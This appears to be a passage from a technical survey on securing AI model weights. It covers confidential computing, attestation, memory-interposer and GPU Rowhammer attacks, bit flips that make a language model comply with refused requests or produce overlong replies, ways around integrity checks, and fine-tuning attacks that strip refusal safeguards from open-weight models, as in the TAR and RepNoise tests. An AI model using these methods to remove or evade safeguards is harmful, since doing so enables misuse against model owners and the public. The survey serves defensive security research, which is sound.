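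The loader contains no secrets, so anyone can read its code and confirm that it does nothing with the weights except run the model. But a compromised build machine or a dishonest party compiling the program could add something that isn't in the source code. The white paper's best remedy is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and checks that the result is identical to the published program.

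Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a protected region inside the accelerator that holds the weights, where hardware firewalls block access from the host. When a model spans several GPUs, recent NVIDIA systems also encrypt the traffic between them.

The white paper doesn't cover the links between accelerators, and securing them is still partly an open problem. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested servers with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs, where a customer can rent some of the GPUs as one protected unit. The customer can verify the processor and the GPUs, but not the host software that sets the routes between GPUs.

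### What each part protects

Some of these measures keep the weights secret, while others keep the weights or the code from changing.

| Measure | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted files | The provider cannot read the weights in storage | Authenticated encryption reveals changes by anyone without the data key |
| Attestation | Unapproved software does not get the key | The key server knows that the approved loader started |
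| Protected host memory | The hypervisor sees only encrypted data | Access rules block the host's software, but hardware can still replay old data |
| Firewalled GPU memory | The host cannot read it | The host cannot write to it |
| Encrypted links | An eavesdropper sees only encrypted data | Authenticated encryption reveals changes in transit |

The measurements identify the loader but not the weights, because the same loader can run many models. A thief with the data key could alter the weights and re-encrypt them, and the approved loader would accept them. Red Hat's design, which it is exploring with the open-source project Tinfoil, therefore both encrypts and signs the weights. If the loader checks the publisher's signature inside the TEE, nobody can swap the files between the check and loading.

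The model owner no longer has to trust the provider's administrators, but does have to trust the chip makers, whose keys authenticate every report, and the people who write and build the loader. The owner's trust in whoever controls the key server matters most, because they can decide which machines get the key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key server. The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud account could edit the access policy to give themselves permission and decrypt the weights. The provider could do the same. A server that the model owner runs elsewhere avoids this, but the owner has to build it securely and check attestation reports correctly. The third option is to run the key server inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. This is hard because some TEEs have no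 permanent storage, and a key held only in memory is lost when the machine restarts.

The white paper also recommends logging every decryption. For very dangerous models, the owner could keep the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. Owners also have to remove old loaders' measurements from the approved list, because an attacker can start a loader with a known flaw, pass attestation and exploit the flaw once the key arrives.

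Encryption does not make theft harmless, since a thief can store the encrypted files until someone steals the key or breaks the encryption.

### RAND's security levels

In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, defined five security levels for model weights. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models with dangerous capabilities. They are meant to protect against attackers ranging from leading hacking groups and state-sponsored teams to the most capable nation-states. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, co-wrote the RAND report.

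According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at both levels when it is available, on three conditions:

- The TEE has protections against physical attacks.
- The TEE generates the key that encrypts the weights and stores it inside.
- Auditors have examined the code that runs in the TEE, and someone has signed it.

The second condition in effect requires the key server to be inside the TEE. At SL5, RAND also recommends that the owner employ experts to search for unknown flaws in every component that protects the weights. At these levels, an owner might also keep the weights from its own staff by training the model inside a TEE or destroying the unencrypted copies after encryption.

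### What it costs in speed

Confidential mode reduces a server's output by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of about a fifth on the older H100 GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the newer B200 with confidential mode on and off. Yin and Wang made the same comparison on the B300.

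| Hardware | Model and software | Loss of throughput | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × H100 | Mistral-7B | 17.7% | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference* |
| 1 × H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21.1% | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference* |
| 1 × B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang, 64 requests at once | 38.9% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 1 × B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang, 256-token answers | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
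| 8 × B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang, 2,048-token answers | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 × B200 | Training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 1 × B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, vLLM | 13.0% | Yin and Wang |
| 1 × B300 | Gemma-4-26B, vLLM | 27.6% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | GPT-OSS-120B at a low, fixed request rate | 1.1% | Yin and Wang |

Both teams found that computation inside the GPU ran at almost full speed. Asad and Grunseid say that data in GPU memory is encrypted, while Yin and Wang say that the hardware protects it only with a firewall. The firewall account fits the speeds better, since encrypting every read would probably slow the GPU noticeably.

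The delay comes from communication between the host and the GPU. Each encrypted command that starts a GPU computation takes about 12 microseconds longer. Asad and Grunseid ran a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model in vLLM with a batch of eight requests. Each decode step needed about 185 of these commands, which added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Throughput fell by a third. A larger batch makes each step longer but adds no commands, so the relative loss shrinks.

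SGLang's 38.9% loss comes instead from copying new tokens back to the host. The engine normally does this while the GPU starts the next step, but in confidential mode the copy blocks everything else and the GPU waits. A software patch that moves the copying to a separate worker removes nearly all of this loss. In vLLM, Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss in one test by switching off a scheduling option that is on by default.

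Traffic between GPUs is harder to speed up, and encryption cut its bandwidth by 10% to 18% on the B200. This matters most when prompts are long relative to the answers, because the GPUs exchange much more data during prefill. On eight GPUs, the loss was about 14% for 256-token answers.

Starting a model can also take much longer. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B with vLLM's standard loader and 8.4 seconds with one designed for confidential mode. With the standard loader, every crash would be followed by a wait of almost five minutes, so a request that crashes the server would cause a longer outage.

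Both teams work for companies that offer confidential computing (Confidential.ai and Phala), so they have a reason to show that the losses are avoidable. But they also published the bad results for standard software, which operators should expect if they install an engine without changes.

### Who says they use it

The clearest large-scale deployment is Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, which SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists among real systems that rely on attestation. It is meant to protect users' messages from Meta, not a model from a cloud provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud machines with TEEs.

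Most of the other announcements come from companies selling the technology. Fortanix (2026) announced in October that its product for running AI in TEEs now works with Confidential Containers, the open-source Kubernetes system on which NVIDIA's design is based. It named NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Cisco and others as supporters, but this doesn't mean they run their own models this way. Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* (2026) reports that Spectro Cloud is combining Fortanix's attestation with its own software for private data centres.

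OPAQUE, another vendor, published an open standard in September for tying weights to approved hardware. Its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Red Hat described its work with Tinfoil in 2025 as development, not a supported product. The Anthropic white paper sets out principles for a system but doesn't describe one in use.

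### Circuit boards between processor and memory

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that read or change protected memory with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The attacks exploit a tradeoff in server processors between security and the amount of memory protected. Early SGX had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 MB. To protect up to 1 TB, Intel switched to encryption that always gives the same result for the same data at the same address. It also dropped the checks that would detect whether an attacker had altered data or put back old data.

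Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer that cost less than €50 to alter the signals on the memory connection so that two addresses lead to the same memory location. According to Keysight (2025), this let the attacker read and write SGX memory at will and falsify attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP.

WireTap reads data without altering it. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built the interposer from second-hand parts for under $1,000 (SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). They recorded encrypted values and matched them against a dictionary of known ones. They extracted a machine's SGX attestation key within 45 minutes (SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*).

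Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the listening method to DDR5, which the latest servers use. The attacker needs control of the operating system's kernel as well as physical access. The equipment again costs under $1,000, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup.

With TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that Intel processors use to authenticate TDX and SGX reports. The machine they took it from was rated fully up to date by Intel's system. With the key, they could sign a false report for any machine. They could also present another computer's NVIDIA attestation report as their own, so their GPU work passed the check while running without protection.

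Forging a report is more serious than reading one machine's memory because a forged report can be used anywhere. Suppose an attacker has copied a model's encrypted weights from storage. The attacker could buy a server with a suitable Intel processor, extract the processor's key at home, and sign a report that lists the approved loader and a public key of the attacker's choosing. A key server that checks only the signature and the measurements would send back the data key. A dishonest provider could also run altered weights while showing customers a forged report that passes verification. Customers could then detect the change only by testing the model's answers.

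#### What the vendors answered

Intel and AMD consider these attacks outside what their products protect against. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE for the first two, because it never promised that its memory encryption would protect integrity against someone with physical access. It repeated that position after *TEE.fail* (2025). For attacks like Battering RAM, Intel points to an optional integrity mode on its newer Xeon processors. It also suggests that customers use the platform certificates in attestation to identify a machine's owner and so judge its physical security.

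This answer is reasonable for a company that rents machines in a large, guarded data centre and worries mainly about remote intruders. It is weaker given that confidential computing was meant to avoid trusting the provider. KU Leuven's researchers say that maintenance staff or a government conducting surveillance, for example, could install an interposer without leaving a trace.

Chuang and colleagues describe a remedy in which key servers accept only processors on a list of those known to be in secure locations. An attacker with a server at home would then fail the check, even with a genuine key from that server. Some blockchain projects are already adopting this. It doesn't help if someone has attacked one of the approved machines, and the model owner has to trust whoever compiled the list.

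RAND's condition that a TEE protect against physical attacks is difficult to meet with these products alone. RAND's separate guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, repeats a digital-asset company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The interposer attacks show that this is false for current servers. An owner aiming for SL4 would have to add guards, locked racks or tamper-detecting cases, none of which appear in an attestation report.

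### Newer attacks, some without hardware

In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues describe an active attack on DDR5 memory. Their interposer makes the memory module silently discard a write, so the processor later reads the old data as if it were current. The old data still decrypts correctly, so the encryption does not reveal the attack. On Intel TDX, they used this to put a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge its reports.

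SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attack costs under $200 and requires control of the server's software and brief physical access. The effect on SEV-SNP was more limited. Intel and AMD again called the attack out of scope. An integrity check alone would probably not stop it, because the stale data was valid when the processor wrote it.

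Other attacks in 2026 needed no physical access, so the argument about scope doesn't apply to them. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) changed the routing inside AMD processors so that the security co-processor treated SEV-SNP's protections as set up when they weren't. The host could then read and write the protected memory and forge reports. Tom's Hardware reports a success rate of 100%. *Mior* (2026) achieves a similar result by redirecting the co-processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls.

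Mior requires an attacker to control the hypervisor and the server's BIOS, its start-up software, according to The Hacker News. A provider controls both. AMD's security firmware for Mior is dated 12 August, and the company planned to give server makers the remaining update in December. Firmware can fix such flaws, so they are less lasting than the weakness that interposers exploit, but a key server has to refuse machines that haven't installed the update.

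Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden also found a weakness in connections that combine attestation with TLS. An attacker can redirect a client to a compromised machine while the client believes it has verified the right server. SC Media reports that the researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. Attestation identifies the software but not where it runs, so a list of approved machines would help here too.

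An attacker may also learn secrets without reading memory directly. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that used changes in encrypted memory to extract model weights.

### Flaws inside the protected area, and the off switch

A TEE isolates a program from the host but does not fix the program's bugs. Attestation can confirm that an approved version of vLLM started, but that version may still have a flaw that lets a single request crash the server. NVIDIA says its design doesn't cover application vulnerabilities. A flaw that lets an attacker run code is especially serious here, because that code would run in the same protected area as the decrypted weights. The white paper recommends leaving out every library and open port that the loader doesn't need.

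If the parties approve a loader that leaves vLLM's /update_weights path open, the boot measurements will still match after someone uses that path to replace the weights. The host cannot read or write the GPU's protected region, but a fault in the memory itself could still flip a bit there.

The provider still controls power and scheduling, and can stop the virtual machine, refuse to start it or cut its network connection. Attestation can't prevent any of this, as NVIDIA acknowledges. Attestation also adds a point of failure, since a machine that restarts while the key server is unreachable cannot decrypt its weights. Customers can still slow a protected server with ThinkTrap's prompts, as they could any other.

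## Bit flips in accelerator memory

Electrical disturbance can change a model's weights in accelerator memory even after an operator has verified the files and loaded them inside protected hardware. That memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read anything in it. If a program rapidly opens the same row thousands of times, cells in nearby rows leak charge and some of them change value. Researchers have studied this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory since 2014. Write permissions do not prevent it, because the attacker never writes to the cells that change.

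DRAM cells leak charge even when undisturbed, so the chip regularly restores every row. In GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards, this happens at least once every 32 milliseconds, so an attacker has to cause the flip within that time. The chips also look for rows that a program opens unusually often and restore their neighbours early. Attackers get around this by also opening many decoy rows.

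### What one flip does to a 16-bit weight

A common 16-bit format, FP16, stores a number as one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction / 1024)

A weight of 0.02 has a sign of 0, an exponent of 9 and a fraction of 287, which gives 2^(−6) × 1.28. The effect of a flip depends on which of the 16 bits changes:

| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
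|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.01999 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.01 |
| Sign bit | −0.02 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1,311 |

Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. Nearly all the weights in a model are smaller than 1 and have a 0 in that position. Flipping the bit turns a weight of 0.02 into about 1,311. A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results, so one weight of that size among thousands near 0.02 dominates its sum for almost any input.

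Qwen3-8B uses a different 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits. In bfloat16, the same flip turns 0.02 into about 7 × 10^36, which would probably produce infinities and obviously nonsensical output. Weights stored as 8-bit integers are less vulnerable, because a flip can change a weight by at most 128 steps in a range of 256.

Only one bit in a 16-bit weight is the highest exponent bit, so a flip at a random position usually has little effect. An attacker has to get the right part of the model into a memory location where bits are known to flip.

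### From eight flips to control of the computer

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first known Rowhammer bit flips on a GPU. The researchers found eight flips in the four memory banks they tested on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6. The attacker needed no special privileges, only the ability to run ordinary CUDA programs on a card time-shared with the victim. The researchers placed the victim's weights in a memory row with a known weak cell and flipped the highest exponent bit of one weight. Accuracy fell below 1% in all five models they tested, in one case from 80% to 0.1%, though all five were image classifiers rather than language models.

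GPUHammer flipped few bits because refresh timing limited how often it could open a row. GDDR6 chips pause to refresh about every 1.9 microseconds, and GPUHammer opened the row next to its target once between pauses, filling the remaining time with decoys. The target's charge was restored every 32 milliseconds, so GPUHammer could open the neighboring row about 16,800 times before each restoration. The weakest cells needed about 12,000 openings to flip.

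Three more attacks followed in April 2026. Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, hammered the rows on both sides of the target, which doubles the disturbance. On the same A6000, their method caused 379 flips and GPUHammer's code caused 11. Of the 379, 347 went from 0 to 1, the direction that makes a small weight enormous. Hu and colleagues also tested more cards than anyone before them. Sixteen of 17 A6000s had between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte, so the weakness varies greatly between cards of the same model.

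All three attacks could do more than damage weights, because they targeted page tables. A GPU uses these tables to translate a program's addresses into physical locations and to keep programs out of each other's memory, and it stores them in the same DRAM as other data. A flip in the attacker's own table can make an entry point to another page table, which the attacker's program can then edit to read and write all of the GPU's memory. With that access, the attacker can copy a model's weights or set any of them to any value, without being limited to the bits that can be flipped.

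In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues flipped bits in the memory of the RTX 3060, a widely used desktop card. They produced 1,171 flips on that card and 202 on an A6000, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. GeForge and GDDRHammer could also reach the host computer's memory, but only when the host's IOMMU was off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that restricts which parts of host memory a device can use, and Ubuntu systems often leave it disabled.

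In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) took over the host with the IOMMU on. The GPU is allowed to write to some of the memory that NVIDIA's driver uses, and the driver trusts the data there. By corrupting that data, an ordinary GPU program obtained full administrator rights.

GPUBreach can also corrupt a model's answers without changing its weights. Lin and colleagues altered one branch in the GPU copy of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix arithmetic library, and accuracy fell from as much as 80% to 0%. A check that covered only the weights would miss this change.

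Google paid the GPUBreach team $600 for the report. heise online's *GPUBreach* contrasts this with the $43,000 Google sometimes pays for a serious Chrome flaw, and concludes that Google does not consider the danger particularly high.

| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips per GB on an A6000 | Stopped by error-correcting memory? | Reached the host with the IOMMU on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 | Yes | Not attempted |
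| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 | Yes | No |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, A6000 | 18 | Yes, on cards that have it | No |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | Yes | Yes |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | No | Yes, with one rare flip |

All of these cards use GDDR6, and every attack required running code on the GPU. A co-tenant who shares the card can do this, as can someone who gets code onto the server through a malicious model repository or a flaw in the serving engine, but a customer who only sends prompts to an endpoint cannot.

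### Error-correcting memory and GPUThor

TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer by advising customers to make sure error-correcting memory (ECC) was on across several generations of workstation and data-centre GPUs. ECC stores extra check bits with the data. On the A6000, it uses 6.25% of the memory and slows some work by up to 10%. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off.

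ECC on these cards can correct one flipped bit in a small group of data and can detect, but not correct, two. Three flips can look exactly like a single flip somewhere else, in which case the hardware flips a fourth bit, reports a corrected single-bit error and passes on bad data.

The earlier attacks caused so few flips that two almost never fell in the same group. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 25 August 2026) greatly increased the number by opening the rows next to the target far more often than the decoys. Earlier attempts to do this on GPUs had failed, apparently because the GPU merges repeated requests for the same row into one. GPUThor avoids the merging and opens each row next to the target about 6.6 times per refresh interval, or roughly 110,000 times in 32 milliseconds.

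If N flips land at random among G groups, the expected number of groups with two flips is approximately

expected double flips = N² / (2 × G)

A hundred times as many flips therefore produces ten thousand times as many double flips. Lin and colleagues hammered four banks on each card with ECC off and counted how many flips fell within the same 16 bytes. The formula predicts their results fairly well:

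| Card | Flips in four banks | Double flips expected | Double flips found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A6000 | 57,247 | 49 | 53 |
| A5000 | 94,389 | 265 | 306 |
| A4500 | 18,756 | 10 | 15 |
| A4000 | 18,192 | 10 | 13 |

GPUHammer's code caused 22 flips on the same A6000, and for that many flips the formula gives an expected 0.000007 double flips. ECC had looked like a complete defence because attacks like this one caused so few flips.

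The researchers infer that each 16 bytes of data has one check byte. If so, ECC may be a little weaker than described, because a code needs nine check bits to detect every double flip in 128 bits of data.

#### What happened with ECC switched on

Lin and colleagues could enable ECC only on their own A6000, because the provider of the three cards they rented did not offer the option. In four banks they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that it missed. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that the attack gives administrator rights on all four models with ECC enabled, but the researchers tested ECC only on the A6000.

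Each uncorrectable error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it, so the attack is also a denial of service. The A6000 had about one such error per hour of hammering. The researchers assume a repair time of 0.3 hours, based on a study of cloud GPUs, and calculate that the machine would be unavailable 22.7% of the time, or about five and a half hours a day.

When a row has an uncorrectable error, the card replaces it with a spare, but each bank has only eight spares. The ninth error in one bank marks the card as defective, and reaching that point took 18 hours on the A6000. Under NVIDIA's policy, the owner can then return the card, so a dishonest owner could use the attack to get a free replacement.

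An attacker can also use these errors to take control of the host. After the GPU detects a double flip, the driver needs up to 10 milliseconds to stop the running programs, which can still use the corrupted data during that time. Of the 94 errors, 26 fell in places where they could redirect a page table entry. The attack then needs less than a millisecond to overwrite the record in host memory of the attacker's privileges, and the new privileges remain after the GPU fails.

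This version requires the IOMMU to be off. The triple flip caused no crash, so the researchers could combine it with GPUBreach's method to take over the host with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable flips without triggering the spare rows took four days, and the attack took under two minutes. That one triple flip is the only evidence that an attack can defeat ECC and the IOMMU together, although the A5000 was much more vulnerable and had two triple flips with ECC off.

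According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing among research institutions, NVIDIA now advises customers to combine ECC with an enforced IOMMU, use data-centre products where they need more assurance, and watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and replaced rows. A driver update alone does not solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

### Data-centre accelerators

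No public test has caused bit flips on a data-centre GPU. Lin and colleagues found none when they ran GPUThor on the A10, L4, L40 and A30, and GPUHammer found none on an A100. Large models mostly run on accelerators with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), such as the A100 and H100, while the A10, L4 and L40 use GDDR6, like the vulnerable workstation cards. The L40 is closely related to the L40S, on which Wang and colleagues tested Fill and Squeeze.

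A design's age seems to matter as much as its memory type. GPUThor failed on NVIDIA's newer Ada workstation cards, and none of the eight RTX 6000 Ada cards in Hu and colleagues' study had bit flips. Hu and colleagues list those cards as GDDR6X, but the GPUThor paper appears to count them as GDDR6.

These negative results are weaker evidence than the positive ones because Lin and colleagues hammered only 1 GB on each of the additional cards, with patterns they had developed for older cards. They say the newer memory may be immune, or its built-in protection may need a different pattern. The A6000 itself seemed fairly resistant in 2025, with eight flips in four banks.

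From the A100 onwards, data-centre GPUs can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that hit it, so other programs keep running. This does not help when ECC miscorrects a triple flip as if it were a single one, because the GPU detects no uncorrectable error to confine.

### Flips that change what a language model writes

The experiments on real hardware measured damage mostly on image classifiers. For language models, researchers usually choose the most harmful bits by computer search. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2025) used at most 25 chosen flips to make models comply with requests they would normally refuse. *GPUBreach* lists this among the things that GPU bit flips can do.

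*BitHydra* (2025) uses bit flips to lengthen a model's replies. Malicious prompts can also do this, but the flips affect every user of the model. The attack looks for the flips that most reduce the probability of the end-of-sequence token. A model's last layer has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary and computes the token's score from that row, so a few changes to one row can suppress one token without changing the other tokens' scores. Three flips made Llama 3 reach the cap of 2,048 tokens on every test prompt. The search needed only four sample prompts.

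If the flips cut the chance of stopping at each token from 1 in 400 to 1 in 10,000, the average reply under a cap of 2,048 tokens would grow from about 400 tokens to about 1,850. The attacker need not send or pay for any of these requests, and limits on each customer's use would penalize the victims. A cap on output still limits the cost of each reply.

BitHydra's flips were simulated, meaning that software changed the chosen bits directly. Real memory gives an attacker much less choice. Suppose the attacker can decide which physical page holds a piece of the model but not which bits in the page are weak. A GPU page is usually 2 MB, or 16.8 million bits. If a whole 48 GB A6000 flipped at the rate GPUThor achieved in four banks, it would have about 5.5 million weak bits, and

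pages with a weak bit in one given position = 5.5 million / 16.8 million ≈ 0.33

The attacker would therefore have roughly a 30% chance of finding a place on the card where they could flip one particular bit of the model, and about a 2% chance of being able to flip three particular bits. At GPUHammer's rate, the chance for one bit is about 1 in 20,000. The odds would be better for an attacker who could use any of many alternative bits.

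This obstacle matters less if the attacker targets page tables. A single flip there can give write access to GPU memory, and the attacker can then make BitHydra's three changes directly, without weak cells in the right places. In that case the simulated results are a fair guide to the harm, though the attacker still needs a vulnerable card and a way to run code on it.

### Checking the weights while they are in use

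To detect a flip, an operator has to check the weights in GPU memory repeatedly while the model runs. The simplest method is to compute a checksum of the weights when the model starts and compare it with a new one at intervals. Each check reads every weight, as does each decode step, so one check per thousand steps adds at least 0.1% to the time spent reading weights, plus the time for the checksum arithmetic. At 35 milliseconds per step, the operator would notice a change within about 35 seconds and could reload the weights from a verified file. Users would receive altered answers until the reload.

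An attacker who knows which checksum is in use can evade a simple one. A plain sum of the weights stays the same if the attacker changes a bit from 0 to 1 in one weight and the bit in the same position from 1 to 0 in another. A parity bit, which records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, misses any two flips in the group.

A secret key closes this gap. The key determines which bits each parity check covers, so the attacker cannot choose flips that cancel out. If each check covers a random half of the bits, any set of flips has a one in two chance of escaping it, and

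chance of escaping all checks = (1/2)^(number of checks)

With 16 parity checks, the chance of missing a random corruption is 1 in 65,536. *SANAI* (November 2026) uses keyed parity and stores the parity bits inside the weights. A 16-bit weight has room for a little extra information because flipping its lowest fraction bit changes its value very little, by only 0.000015 for the example weight.

Keyed checks protect against an attacker who can only cause flips. An attacker with the access GPUBreach gained can read the key if it is stored in GPU memory, or change the code that performs the check. The key and the reference values would be safer on another machine. The check should also cover the arithmetic libraries in GPU memory, since GPUBreach ruined a model's accuracy by changing one. The KV cache changes at every step, so a stored checksum cannot cover it.

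Operators can also look for the hammering itself. *BARE-AI* (October 2026) uses the counters in which NVIDIA's cards record errors corrected by ECC, which should rise suddenly during an attack. Lin and colleagues point out that an attacker might escape notice in these records, either because the counter largely stops rising after a few thousand errors or because the card does not replace a row for a flip that ECC has missed. The attacker can read the counter too, but the GPUThor team found this too slow and instead timed their own program, which took 7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5 when ECC corrected an error.

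| Defence | What it covers | Cost | Result against an attacker who knew about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | All GPU data, against single flips | 6.25% of memory, up to 10% of speed | GPUThor defeated it on one A6000 |
| IOMMU | Host memory, not the weights | Not measured in these attacks | GPUBreach got past it |
| Repeated checksums | Whatever the operator includes | At least 0.1% more reading at one check per thousand steps | No test on a hammered GPU |
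| Error counters | Signs of an attack in progress | Very little | GPUThor's researchers describe ways around them but did not test a monitor |

Memory makers would have to provide stronger protection. Chips could count how often each row is opened and refresh its neighbours before their bits flip, as designs for newer memory already do. Stronger error correction would handle more flips per group but use more memory and bandwidth, and researchers have yet to measure that overhead on GPUs.

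Until then, the most direct precaution for a GDDR6 workstation card is not to share it with people who can run their own code. This keeps out malicious co-tenants but not an intruder who gets in through the serving engine, and GPUThor needs only the rights of an ordinary user.

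## Training open-weight models to resist modification

Signatures and encryption protect weights from outsiders, but anyone who downloads a published model, including people who want to misuse it, can change its weights. A signature doesn't stop them from running an altered copy, and the publisher can't encrypt files that it wants everyone to read.

The publisher also loses the controls of a hosted service, because nobody can restrict access to published weights or filter the inputs and outputs of a private copy (*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, 2025). In October 2026, researchers at CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British government's AI Security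 Institute calls the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Publishers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a few steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo this. Each step adjusts the weights once, using one batch of examples. A model is tamper-resistant if its safeguards survive such changes, and researchers often report the number of steps a safeguard withstood.

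### Training against a simulated attacker

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a model against simulated attacks. They assume that the attacker can change any weight but has only enough computing power for about 500 fine-tuning steps. An attacker with far more computing power could train a new model without safeguards.

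TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, which makes the model's internal representations of dangerous text resemble random noise. It then runs two nested loops:

1. In the inner loop, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model on dangerous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. In the outer loop, the program measures how well the copy predicts dangerous text at several points along those 64 steps.
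3. It calculates which change to the weights would have made the copy predict worse, and applies that change to the original model.
4. In the same update, it adjusts the original to preserve its performance on harmless text.
5. It discards the copy and starts again.

The researchers repeated this 750 times to protect against one kind of dangerous knowledge, for a total of about 48,000 simulated attack steps. The calculation in step 3 is approximate because an exact one would have to trace each weight's effect through all 64 updates. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed amount added to the weights.

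The training minimises

λ_TR × average over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is low when the attacked copy spreads its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens, so that it does no better than guessing. L_retain is the prediction error on harmless text plus a penalty for changing the model's internal representations of that text. The two λ values set the balance between the goals. Raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 lowered the model's biology score after attacks from 39.9% to 35.2%, but its general knowledge score fell from 62.5% to 54.7%.

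An earlier method maximised the attacker's prediction error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack, then fell and stayed low. Rewarding the model for spreading probability evenly across possible next tokens kept the error high throughout.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tests TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons. The questions test the expert knowledge surrounding dangerous facts, rather than the facts themselves. Random guessing gets about 25% of them right.

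| Subject | Score without TAR | With TAR, before attacks | With TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% / 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% / 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% / 60.7% |

The averages cover up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. With RMU, an older method, the biosecurity score rose from 31.2% to 64.9% after the same attacks. TAR's general knowledge score fell by 10.6 points on average, a large loss for a model that people download for ordinary work. Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training on economics texts raised the economics score by five points and the biosecurity score by only two.

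A version of TAR for refusals did less well. After fine-tuning, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training.

### Small changes that overturned the results

Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the tests of TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025, first posted December 2024). RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their program presented the examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates they tried, the most successful run made the model almost as harmful as one without the defence.

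They then reran three attacks from TAR's own tests, each with 1,000 fine-tuning steps. The original paper had reported that two of them failed and the third partly succeeded, restoring the biosecurity score to about 45%. Over five runs with different random orders, each attack raised the score above 60% at least once.

An attacker can repeat an attack in private and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

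chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

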